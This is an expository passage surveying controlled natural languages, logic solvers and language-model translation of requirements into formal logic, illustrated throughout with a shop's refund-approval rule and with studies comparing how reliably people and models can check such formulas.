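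The check also found the conflict over confirming risky commands, described earlier. A satisfiability test could miss it, since the requirements conflict only when the conditions for both arise together. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new wording and repeated the check, but did not report the outcome. They ran the check separately for each category of requirement, so it could not reveal conflicts across categories, such as between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. It also left out probabilities, although two of the conflicting requirements only had to hold with a probability above 0.9.

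### Kuhn's classification of controlled languages

A language's place among these logics is only one of the things a designer has to weigh. Kuhn grades controlled languages from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- *Precision* is how far the text alone determines the meaning.
- *Expressiveness* is the range of statements that the language allows.
- *Naturalness* is how close the language is to ordinary English for a reader.
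- *Simplicity* depends on how many pages a complete description of the language would need. A language that fits on one page scores 5, while one that nobody could describe completely scores 1 or 2.

English and propositional logic are at opposite ends of all four scales.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SBVR Structured English | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
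| ACE | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TBNLS | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| E2V | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| First-order logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

ACE does not get the top score for precision because its formulas leave plurals and modal verbs partly undefined until someone adds axioms. SBVR Structured English scores lower on precision because it has no formal grammar and relies on the reader's knowledge of English. It scores higher than ACE on expressiveness because its rules can be about concepts as well as individual things. TBNLS, a language of 15 templates for testing car software, is exact, but its sentences are not quite English. One begins "If Button B4 is down occurs". E2V has 15 grammar rules and nine built-in function words, and corresponds to the fragment of English with relative clauses, transitive verbs and pronouns that refer to the nearest candidate.

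Across the 100 languages in the survey, the more precise ones tend to be simpler (a rank correlation of 0.90) and less expressive (−0.66). However, a language can be precise and readable and still have roughly the power of first-order logic. PENG, a language inspired by ACE, scores 5 for precision, 3 for expressiveness and 4 for naturalness.

None of the four scales measures how hard automatic checking is. PENG and E2V are equally precise and natural, but a satisfiability test is guaranteed to finish only for E2V. The expressiveness scale is only a rough guide, since a language reaches level 3 only if it has negation and general "if … then" rules about several things at once, such as the rule about withdrawn approvals. Kuhn intended the scales to describe languages rather than rank them, and a team that needs guaranteed answers has to look up the underlying logic separately.

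### Restricting the English or accepting timeouts

A team can ensure that every check ends by writing its rules in a restricted form of English, such as E2V or OWL ACE, the subset of ACE that translates into OWL. Both can express the refund rule. E2V cannot express the rule about withdrawn approvals as written, so the shop would have to simplify that rule or enforce it in some other way. Even a check that is guaranteed to end may take too long to be useful.

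The alternative is to keep the full logic and set a time limit. A prover will eventually find any contradiction. To show that rules are consistent, a second program can search for an example, starting with a shop that contains one thing, then two, and so on. Some rule sets defeat both methods:

> There is at least one manager.
>
> Every manager reports to a manager.
>
> No manager reports to himself.
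>
> If X reports to Y and Y reports to Z then X reports to Z.

These rules contain no contradiction, so a search for one never succeeds. A search through finite shops never succeeds either, because the rules are true only if the chain of managers never ends. The rules are logically satisfiable, but no real company can satisfy them, because someone has to be at the top. The fourth rule relates three people at once, as the grid did.

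A compromise is to check the rules for a fixed, finite number of things, which reduces first-order logic to propositional logic. For example, a program can establish that the reporting rules have no solution with at most five managers. Such a result applies only up to the chosen size, but that may be enough for a shop that knows how many managers it employs.

Some recent tools help developers build a controlled language for a solver they have already chosen. *A General Framework for Representing Controlled Natural Language Sentences* (2025) presents one such tool, CNLWizard. Its ready-made patterns include "It is prohibited that …" and variables with a stated range, such as between 0 and 10. In the paper's own evaluation, defining a language with CNLWizard took far less code than an earlier tool required for one of the same solvers.

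The worst case is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, generated random sets of sentences from five fragments of English. Sets with few sentences per noun or verb were almost always satisfiable, and sets with many were almost always contradictory. Both kinds are easy to check, and the hard problems lie in a narrow band between them. In propositional logic with three alternatives per clause, for example, the hard problems cluster around 4.17 clauses per variable.

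Madusanka and colleagues took their problems from this band, where between 35% and 65% of sets were satisfiable. They used Z3, a widely used solver, to label 140,000 sets from each fragment, including one with pronouns that belonged to the NExpTime class. The result is encouraging, although the sets from the harder fragments had at most eight nouns and eight verbs, and a company's policies could easily have hundreds. But people don't write policies at random. Most rules concern only a few concepts, so a program can often split a large set into small groups, as FRET does.

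A shop like the one in the example seems better off keeping the full logic and accepting an occasional timeout. A decidable language would restrict the shop whenever it needed a rule the language couldn't express, whereas a prover would probably handle the shop's satisfiability tests in seconds. Timeouts matter more if a program has to approve every policy update without human help, because a timeout leaves the update undecided. The shop could then confine automatic updates to a decidable fragment and send the rest to a person. Realisability checks are harder to plan for, since Kind 2 timed out on parts of a set of only 42 requirements.

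Whichever option the shop chooses, its software should report a timeout as "unknown". If it treats "no contradiction found within a minute" as "consistent", it will approve the rule sets that were hardest to check.

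## Language models as translators into controlled English and logic

Every check described so far starts from a formula, and someone has to write it. Language models now do much of this work, by one of three routes:

- *Direct translation.* The model reads the English and writes the formula.
- *A structured form.* The model builds a tree or fills in fields, and a fixed program converts the result into a formula.
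- *A controlled language.* The model rewrites the requirement in restricted English, a person reads and corrects it, and a parser translates it.

| Route | Where an error can enter | Who or what could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | The model chooses the vocabulary, the logical structure and the notation together, and can get any of them wrong. | A solver rejects bad notation. Only someone who reads logic can spot a wrong meaning. |
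| Structured form | The model can split the sentence in the wrong place. The conversion program can have a faulty rule, which affects every requirement that uses it. | A program can find missing parts. An engineer can spot a wrong split in a diagram of the tree. |
| Controlled language | The model can change the meaning as it rewrites. The parser can assign a reading that people don't expect. | The parser rejects invalid sentences. The person responsible for the rule can notice a changed meaning. |

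Suppose the model reverses the arrow in the refund rule. The head of customer service would probably miss the mistake in a formula, but would easily see it in "If a manager approves an order then an assistant refunds the order."

### Direct translation and its conflicting scores

Published results for direct translation vary widely. In the FOLIO team's evaluation, GPT-4 translated about 52% of problems correctly without worked examples, while in the MALLS team's evaluation it scored around 80%. Both datasets contain wrong reference formulas, but *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) finds a larger problem in how the two teams scored the translations.

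In FOLIO's test, the model translates a whole story and a conclusion, and a prover determines whether the conclusion follows. One wrong formula can fail the entire story, and several wrong formulas can still lead to the right verdict. The MALLS score compares each formula with a reference, but it treats every predicate as simply true or false and ignores the quantifiers. It would therefore give full marks to this version of the refund rule:

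> ∃o ((Order(o) ∧ Refunds(assistant, o)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, o)))

This formula is true if there is even one order that the assistant never refunds, whatever happens to the others. The score can also penalise a correct translation. In one example, a formula lost an eighth of the marks because it used the predicate CountryInEU where the reference had separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU.

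Both tests also combine choosing a vocabulary with translating into it. Brunello and colleagues tested only the translation, giving each model the signature and the English meaning of every symbol. A solver then checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference formula.

| Model | Grade Grinder Corpus (159 sentences) | FOLIO (1,565 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
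| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

The true figures are probably higher, since the models saw no worked examples and errors in FOLIO's reference answers lowered their scores. A later survey by Brunello and colleagues concludes that frontier reasoning models do well at this task and recommends that other researchers also supply the vocabulary and test for equivalence.

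A model could score well by memorising the datasets, so Brunello and colleagues added tests with newly generated formulas. In one, the model had to pick the correct formula from a list with up to eight altered versions, for example with ∃ in place of ∀. o3-mini chose correctly every time on the Grade Grinder sentences and 95% of the time on FOLIO. In a harder test, the model had to rank the correct formula and an equivalent one at the top and two forms of its negation at the bottom. o3-mini did this for 89% of the Grade Grinder sentences and GPT-4o-mini for only 32%, although GPT-4o-mini had translated 84% of these sentences correctly. A model that writes good formulas may therefore not be able to review them reliably.

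In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) measured how well a model performs when it must also choose the vocabulary. They trained Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from MALLS and a similar dataset.

| Model and help given | Equivalent to the reference | After matching similar predicate names |
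|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, with the right predicate names among others | 69% | 69% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, no list of names | 39% | 55% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, trained to predict the names first | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, a few worked examples but no list | 18% | 29% |

Vossel and colleagues conclude that finding the right predicates is the main bottleneck, but their test partly measures whether a model picks names close to those in the reference. The data contain almost 63,000 different predicates in 50,000 formulas, so a model often has to guess an arbitrary name, and a sensible formula counts as wrong if its names differ too much. ACE's parser would score close to zero even for sentences it translates perfectly, because its formulas use "object" and "predicate" in place of the reference's predicates.

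A shop can avoid much of this difficulty by defining its vocabulary once, as SBVR requires, and giving that vocabulary to the model with each new rule. The shop still has to decide whether the vocabulary should describe orders or individual refunds, and none of these scores measures how well a model would make that decision.

### NL2Logic: a syntax tree built clause by clause

Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, describe a system that asks a language model for one small decision at a time:

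1. A separate model divides the text into sentences.
2. The language model classifies each sentence as atomic (it states a single relation), quantified, or logical (it contains a connective such as "and", "if" or "not").
3. If the sentence is quantified, the model picks out the quantifier and rewrites the rest with a variable. If it is logical, the model identifies the outermost connective and rewrites each part as a sentence of its own.
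4. Each rewritten part goes back to step 2 until only atomic sentences remain. The model turns each of these into a predicate with its arguments.
5. A fixed program goes through the finished tree twice. It first declares every constant, variable and predicate, and then writes the formula in the solver's notation.

With the refund rule, a successful run might look like this:

| Sentence to analyse | Outermost structure |
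|---|---|
| The assistant must not refund an order unless a manager has approved it. | for every o |
| If o is an order and the assistant refunds o, then a manager approves o. | if … then |
| o is an order and the assistant refunds o. | and |
| A manager approves o. | there is an m |
| m is a manager and m approves o. | and |

The remaining atomic sentences become Order(o), Refunds(assistant, o), Manager(m) and Approves(m, o), and the fixed program combines them into the refund formula used earlier.

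The model has to find the quantifier first, though. If it starts with "unless", it produces two independent sentences, "The assistant refunds an order" and "A manager approves an order". Nothing connects the two orders, so once a manager has approved any order, the assistant may refund every order. The fixed program would convert this tree without reporting an error. Putra and colleagues acknowledge that NL2Logic doesn't handle references between sentences, and step 3 can turn a reference within a sentence into a reference between sentences.

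Words with a built-in negative also cause trouble. The model sometimes analysed "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then analysed that as another negation, and so on without end. There is a related mistake in one of the paper's illustrations, where the sentence describes Rina as possibly "a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug", but the printed formula describes a student who is aware of it.

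Putra and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. Each problem asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises, contradicts them, or does neither. The baseline, grammar-constrained decoding, prevents a model from writing anything that would break the grammar of the target notation. Averaged over the models, the share of correct answers was:

| Dataset | Baseline | NL2Logic |
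|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 24% | 36% |
| LogicNLI | 13% | 37% |

These are gains of 12 and 23 percentage points, rather than the 30% in the paper's summary. More importantly, there are three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right. With NL2Logic, most models produced valid notation over 90% of the time, so the remaining problem is capturing what the sentences mean. One likely cause is that the system translates sentences separately, so one formula may use "father" and another "parent" with nothing to connect them. The solver then cannot derive a conclusion from them.

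The two largest Gemma models did better on FOLIO with the baseline than with NL2Logic. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 61% with the baseline and 40% with NL2Logic. Breaking sentences into clauses seems to help small models with notation, but it can hinder a model that already handles whole sentences well. NL2Logic did much better on ProofWriter, a dataset of automatically generated problems. Using it for the translation step of an existing system, Logic-LM, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40% to 91%.

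### Req2LTL: scopes and conditions before temporal logic

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, use a similar division of labour for linear temporal logic. Their system, Req2LTL, has the language model build a tree from three kinds of parts. *Atomic propositions* are facts such as "the temperature exceeds 50". *Scopes* apply to one part of the requirement, as "always" and "in sale mode" do. *Relations*, such as "and", "implies" and "until", join two parts. The model works in six steps:

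1. It separates the requirement's overall scope from its main clause.
2. It puts the scope at the top of the tree. A mode becomes a condition, so "in sale mode, p" turns into always (sale_mode → p). If the requirement has no scope, the model uses "always".
3. If the main clause has an operator such as "eventually", the model adds it to the tree and continues with the rest of the clause.
4. If the clause contains a relation, the model splits it there and processes both halves in the same way.
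5. If the clause is a single fact, the splitting stops. Otherwise the model rephrases the clause and tries again from step 3.
6. It writes each fact in a standard format with fields for the component, variable, comparison and value.

A fixed program then checks the tree, for example by confirming that every "and" joins two parts, and converts it into a formula from the bottom up. Engineers can inspect the tree as a diagram before the conversion.

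The main test used 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems, and experts wrote a reference formula for each requirement. When GPT-4o translated the requirements directly, it found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but combined them correctly in only 49 of the 112 formulas. Under one requirement, the output "will be set" to one of four navigation methods in a certain mode. GPT-4o's formula required the output to be set immediately, whereas the experts' formula allowed some delay.

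| Method | Correct with GPT-4o | Correct with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| NL2TL, the best of three earlier methods | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 86.6% |

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of Req2LTL to see which ones mattered. Accuracy with GPT-4o fell to 65.2% without the tree, and to 58.9% with the tree but without the step-by-step procedure, so the tree helped only when the model built it step by step. On three academic datasets with much shorter sentences, Req2LTL and NL2TL both scored about 95%, which suggests that the extra structure helps mainly with long, nested requirements.

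The test left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a reply within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them directly. The spacecraft requirements are also confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment. The 13 formulas that Req2LTL got wrong came from requirements with missing or ambiguous information, such as "as soon as possible". Engineers used the diagrams to correct all 13 within ten minutes, but experts had already identified the wrong formulas by comparing them with the references. A team without reference formulas would first have to find the errors.

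The refund rule shows a weakness in how Req2LTL treats "unless", which Ma and colleagues interpret as "until". In one of their examples, a spacecraft must average the readings of two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. The experts' formula uses the ordinary "until", although the correct translation is weak until.

The refund rule has no stated scope, so a model that followed the six steps literally would put "always" at the top and "until" below it:

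> always ((¬refund) until approved)

This formula requires managers to approve every order, and to keep approving it for ever. Weak until would remove that requirement, but "always" would still restart the ban at every moment, so an approval would count only if it came at the same moment as the refund. If a manager approves an order at moment 1 and the assistant refunds it at moment 2, the formula is false. The tree is well formed and the conversion is correct, so no automatic check of the tree would report an error. An engineer might also miss the problem in the diagram, but a simulator like FRET's would reveal it the first time someone tried to refund an order approved earlier.

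### Whether the intermediate language matters

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared formal languages by having seven language models translate reasoning problems into each of them. A solver then worked out the answers. The averages over two sets of generated problems were:

| Language | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First-order logic, standard symbols | 65.3% |
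| First-order logic, notation of the Python library NLTK | 60.4% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% |
| Pyke, a language of if–then rules | 45.8% |

The first two rows use the same logic, and the gap between them is small enough to be chance. The gap between first-order logic and Pyke is much larger, so the target language seems to matter. The best choice also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did best with answer set programming on average when it had enough room to reason. It also scored 99.0% without any translation, reasoning in ordinary English, compared with 99.8% for its best result with first-order logic. Beiser and colleagues did not test ACE, SBVR or any other controlled English, so their results concern only the choice among formal languages.

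Controlled English should suit language models because they learn from far more English than logic. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) was an early attempt to use this. A language model paraphrased each input in a restricted, English-like language, and a program then mapped the paraphrase to the formal representation. The method worked well with only a small amount of data.

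Bhandiwad, Gattogi and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Bridging Language Models and Knowledge Graphs with Controlled Natural Languages* (2026). They trained models to translate questions for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, into a standard query language and two controlled languages. With the same number of training examples, the models were significantly more accurate in the controlled languages, and they needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. This supports the idea that restricted English is easier for models to write. But a database question is simpler than a requirement in some ways, since it rarely has to express permission, exceptions or the order of events. The benefit may also be smaller for a model that needs no extra training.

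*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) is closer to the shop's problem. It checks confidentiality agreements against a company's policies. A language model first rewrites each policy as a rule, using the template "IF … WITHOUT …". It then "tightens" the rule to cover the policy's underlying concern rather than its exact wording. Another step turns the rule into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for each fact in the formula. When a contract arrives, the model answers these questions from the text, and a solver applies the formula to the answers.

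The test covered 95 policies and five contracts, which gave 475 decisions. To find out what the rewriting contributed, Malik and colleagues also gave different versions of the policies to a language model and asked it to decide directly:

| Version | Correct in a single run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Original policy and a plain-English summary | 83.0% | 77.7% |
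| Original policy and the tightened rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full PolicyGuard system, with logic | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The tightened rule raised single-run accuracy by 8.3 points, but a plain summary raised it by 6.9, so most of the gain came from restating the policy clearly rather than from the controlled format. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a program that called everything compliant would score 86.5%. The full system's advantage is more convincing. It scored 73.7 on a measure that combines how many breaches a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct, compared with 42.2 for direct prompting with the original policy.

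PolicyGuard's template is not ACE or SBVR, but it does give people something to read. In the shop, tightening might produce this:

> IF the assistant issues a [refund / store credit] WITHOUT [manager approval]

The head of customer service would see at once that the rule now covers store credit, which the original did not mention, and could accept or remove the addition. In one of the paper's examples, tightening added a new condition to a rule about marking documents as confidential. However, a language model rather than a parser turns the tightened rule into logic, so someone who approves the rule has not approved the formula that the solver applies.

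Logical English, a controlled language with a fixed translation into Prolog, closes this gap. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, used it for the junction rules in Britain's Highway Code. They connected the translated rules to a traffic simulation, in which monitoring agents record possible violations by vehicles. The project shows that one text can be both a readable rule and a program. It does not compare Logical English with direct translation or measure how well language models write Logical English.

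### Whether strong models still need controlled English

The case against controlled English is that strong models no longer need it. o3-mini translated 94% of the Grade Grinder sentences correctly when given the vocabulary, and today's best models are much stronger. An intermediate step can also make the translation worse. NL2Logic's tree lowered the scores of the largest Gemma models on FOLIO. ACE has no perfect tense, so a model that rewrites the refund rule in ACE may lose "has approved" before parsing begins. A model could instead write the formula directly and explain it in ordinary English to anyone who asks.

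But nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the formula. A model could write a formula about approving orders and then describe it as a rule about approving refunds. With a controlled language, the parser derives the formula from the same sentence the person read. Even a more accurate model would need this link. If a model translates 99% of rules correctly, a company with 300 rules can expect about three wrong formulas, and someone has to find them.

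This is a strong argument for giving people a text they can check, but the model doesn't have to write that text. Translating from logic into English is much easier than the reverse. In their tests, Brunello and colleagues used a fixed program that replaces each symbol in a formula with its English meaning. For the refund formula, such a program might produce:

> For any o, if o is an order and the assistant refunds o, then there is an m such that m is a manager and m approves o.

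The sentence is clumsy, but fixed rules produce it from the formula, so a reversed arrow or a wrong quantifier would show up in it. A shop could let a strong model write the formula directly and show this sentence to the head of customer service. The method relies on correct English meanings for the symbols, and long formulas would quickly become hard to read.

This arrangement seems better for a team that has a model write its rules, because the model does not have to keep to ACE's grammar. A controlled language is still more useful when the people responsible for the rules want to edit them, because they can change a sentence and have the parser translate it again. With the generated sentence, they would have to ask the model for a new formula and then check that too.

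## Testing whether a formula means what the requirement meant

A solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. It can't compare a formula with an English sentence this way, let alone with what the head of customer service meant by it. Brunello and colleagues write in their survey that standard theorem provers can't make this comparison.

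Every test of a translation therefore compares the formula with a substitute for the intended meaning, and a wrong formula can agree with any such substitute. The substitute may be a list of readings that a grammar allows, a second translation, an English version of the formula, or a person's judgment of the formula.

### Comparing the formula with every grammatical reading

Clark and Katz call a formula faithful if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. Their program FOL-Proof, from November 2026, tests this without using a language model for the verdict. Suppose a model has translated "A supervisor reads every complaint" as:

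> ∀c (Complaint(c) → ∃s (Supervisor(s) ∧ Reads(s, c)))

FOL-Proof then works as follows:

1. It checks that the formula is well formed, for example that a quantifier binds every variable.
2. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English. It returns a separate analysis for each way of attaching phrases. The parser's name is ACE, for "Answer Constraint Engine", and it has no connection with Attempto Controlled English.
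3. A second program lists every order of the quantifiers that each analysis allows. Here there are two, one for a single supervisor and one for possibly different supervisors.
4. An adapter converts each reading into a formula by fixed rules and skips readings that contain constructions it does not support.
5. FOL-Proof matches the names of the predicates. It can link "Reads" to "read", but not to a synonym such as "Reviews".
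6. The solver Z3 compares the model's formula with each reading. One match is enough for a certificate. If the search was complete and every supported reading differs, FOL-Proof rejects the formula. Otherwise it abstains.

With its default settings, FOL-Proof would have to abstain on the shop's refund rule, because it doesn't support modal verbs such as "must" or most of the meaning of tenses. The shop would first have to simplify the sentence, much as it would for Attempto.

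Within the English it supports, FOL-Proof made no errors in two tests. In one, Clark and Katz took correct formulas from two datasets and made single changes, such as reversing an arrow or removing a negation. FOL-Proof accepted every original and rejected every altered version, over 62,000 formulas in all. The other test used 2,000 longer sentences, half of them paired with an altered formula. The best alternative, a language model that judged each pair of sentence and formula directly, was right 74.4% of the time.

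The judges and translators were small models, with about seven billion parameters or fewer, so we can't infer from the 74.4% how well a frontier model would judge. The sentences were also simple and repetitive, and the team prepared settings for each dataset's conventions in advance. The perfect scores therefore apply to English that is already close to a controlled language. Even on such English, FOL-Proof certified only 77.8% of the correct translations in the ProofWriter dataset and abstained on the rest.

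When a conclusion depends on several sentences, FOL-Proof is more likely to abstain on at least one of them. In another test, a reasoning program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and all its premises. Every answer was correct, but the program answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in the three datasets. A shop could accept such rates more easily than an automatic question-answering system could, because the shop can send each uncertified rule to a person.

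FOL-Proof can also help a model correct a rejected formula. Clark and Katz gave a model up to three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations. It succeeded in 4.8% of cases when told only that the formula was wrong, and in 22.8% when it also received a diagnosis, for example that a quantifier differed. Showing it the permitted formulas closest to its own raised the rate to 62.6%, but the model could then copy one of them, and the closest permitted formula is not necessarily the one the author meant.

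### Readings that few speakers intend

When FOL-Proof checked translations that models had actually produced, it certified 52 formulas that disagreed with the datasets' reference answers. In each case the formula matched a reading that the grammar allows. Of these, 42 came from sentences of the form "As are not B". A shop might write one to stop the assistant from approving its own refunds:

> Assistants are not managers.

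Nearly everyone would take this to mean that no assistant is a manager. The grammar also lets "not" apply to the whole sentence, which gives "not every assistant is a manager":

> ¬∀x (Assistant(x) → Manager(x))

This formula would also receive a certificate. It is true as long as one assistant is not a manager, so another assistant could be a manager and approve its own refunds. Five more cases involved sentences such as "Some refund is not final", which FOL-Proof accepted as "no refund is final". The last five had the form "Some supervisor reads every complaint", which people do use with either order of the quantifiers.

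Clark and Katz point out that if these cases count as genuine ambiguity, accuracy on both datasets involved rises to 100%. That may be a fair way to score a benchmark, but a shop would count the formula about assistants as a mistake. The certificate shows that the grammar permits the reading and records which reading the formula matched. A shop could therefore ask a person to confirm the reading whenever a sentence has more than one, or it could write "No assistant is a manager" in Attempto Controlled English, where the sentence has only one reading.

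### Agreement between several translations

Another approach is to translate the same text several times and check whether the results agree. Amazon Web Services does this in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that tests a chatbot's statements against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy into formulas, which the company's staff can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.

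Suppose a customer says that an order arrived damaged, and the chatbot replies that the assistant will refund it. A solver counts how many of the three translations support the step from the premise that the order is damaged to the conclusion that the assistant refunds it. By default, all three must support it, or the service reports the translation as ambiguous. If they agree, the solver checks the statement against the policy. Under the refund rule, the chatbot's promise could be true or false, so the service would not approve it. It would return two scenarios, one in which a manager approves the order and the assistant refunds it, and one in which neither happens.

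An and colleagues tested the service on 563 statements about public documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The statement was correct in 1,131 of these.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all in agreement | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all in agreement | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |

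The service meets its target of 99% soundness, but An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 statements the service approved using the three translations, ten were wrong, or about one in 18. It also failed to approve 85% of the correct statements. Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 correct ones.

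This drawback may be acceptable for a bank or an airline, where a wrong promise does more harm than a delay. The chatbot can also revise a rejected answer. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on the policies of six businesses. However, revision stops when the service approves an answer, so the higher rate is not independent evidence that the answers became more accurate.

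Agreement between the three translations doesn't test the policy formulas. If the refund rule has a reversed arrow, the service will check even a perfect translation of the chatbot's answer against the wrong rule. Models can also share a misreading, which was a limitation of the dialysis study too.

Reviewing the policy by hand helps with the first problem. In an airline's refund policy, one sentence denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later section made an exception for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation missed the connection and produced two conflicting rules. After several person-hours of corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct statements, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. The reviewers had used some of the test statements while making the corrections, but about a third were new.

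### Translating the formula back into English

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to translate a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The model starts afresh at each step. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model diagnoses which step went wrong and repairs it.

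The weakness is that the solver never compares anything with the original rule. Suppose the first step drops the timing from "has approved":

1. The original rule requires that a manager has already approved the order.
2. The first formula requires only that a manager approves it at some point.
3. The new English sentence is "If the assistant refunds an order, a manager approves it."
4. The second formula is equivalent to the first, so the test passes.

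The test missed the error because the last two steps were perfect. As models get better at these steps, the solver's comparison will catch fewer mistakes made in the first step. Clark and Katz tried a similar test with a small model on formulas they had deliberately altered, and 78% of the altered formulas from ProofWriter passed.

A person who compared the new sentence with the original might notice that "has" is missing. But a second error can hide the first from the reader too. Suppose the model reverses the arrow, so that the formula means "if a manager approves an order, the assistant refunds it". If the model treats "only if" as "if", it may translate this formula as "The assistant refunds an order only if a manager approves it." This is what the shop wanted, so the head of customer service would accept it. Translating the sentence again with the same error reproduces the wrong formula,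 so the solver's test passes as well. Using the fixed program described earlier to translate the formula into English prevents this.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested their method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and subject, and 85% to 95% passed with the best repair method for each.

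Passing the round trip is some evidence that a formula is correct, perhaps because rules that are hard to translate one way are also hard to translate the other way. A small language model compared the original rules with the English versions. After repair, it judged about 16% of the pairs that had passed to be unrelated or contradictory, against 29% of those that had failed, though the model is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also read 25 formulas without knowing the test results, and judged 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, as well as 8 of the 11 that had failed. A failed round trip is therefore a reason to look at a rule again rather than to discard the formula.

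### Language models as judges of translations

The simplest test is to show a language model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they match. In Clark and Katz's experiments, small models tended to say yes. The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas for the longer sentences but rejected only half of the altered ones. On formulas that other models had written for these sentences, another judge accepted 97.8% of the correct ones and rejected only 4.8% of the wrong ones, so its answers were almost no help in telling them apart.

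Stronger models can be poor judges for other reasons. When asked which step of a failed round trip had gone wrong, GPT-5.2 chose the first for 84% of the traffic rules. The instructions had told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction, and the figure fell to 9%. Claude's answers varied more under the original instructions, and matched the human reader's in 7 of 11 cases.

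Brunello and colleagues list several ways to make judges more reliable, such as giving them examples of formulas that people have corrected, or asking them to choose between two candidates. In one method, a solver compares two candidate formulas and, if they differ, finds a situation where one is true and the other false. The language model then decides which formula fits the sentence. For the refund rule, the situation might be an order that a manager has approved and the assistant has not refunded. Judging this case requires much less logic than judging the formulas, and the shop could ask a person the same question.

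### How well people understand controlled English

Controlled languages rely on people understanding the sentences they approve. Someone who has misread a sentence will still say they understand it, so Kuhn developed a test using *ontographs*, simple diagrams that show a few things and the relations between them. Participants see a diagram and decide whether a statement about it is true. Because the diagram contains no sentences, it favours neither of two languages being compared. *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (2013) reports a later experiment with a similar design, which used four diagrams, with 20 statements about each in three languages.

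In *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (2009), Kuhn concludes that people understood most ACE sentences very well and very quickly. *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) adds that the participants had no particular background in knowledge representation or linguistics. A follow-up compared ACE with a notation based on Manchester OWL, a relatively readable way to write the web language OWL. Kuhn's survey reports that ACE was easier and faster to understand, and the independent review *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014) also reports a higher score for ACE. Experiments on Rabbit, a controlled language for describing classes and relations, gave mixed results.

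These experiments support letting the head of customer service approve an ACE sentence about who approves what. They are weaker evidence for rules about time and obligation, which a diagram of things and relations does not show. Readers could also score well on most sentences and still misread the few where ACE differs from ordinary English. For example, the sentence about the idle assistant looks like a ban on unapproved refunds, so a confident reader could easily approve it. ACE's paraphraser would help only if the reader studied its output closely.

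### How well people understand temporal logic

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a set of temporal rules will lead to. The 62 participants saw a small map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win for blue, allowed blue to lose, or was impossible to follow. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more money for correct answers.

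On average, participants got 45% right. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, and always answering that the specification guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%, because half of them did. Participants leaned towards that answer. They usually recognised good specifications but usually failed to notice when one allowed blue to lose. A shop would worry most about this kind of mistake, since it checks its rules to find the ones that let bad refunds through.

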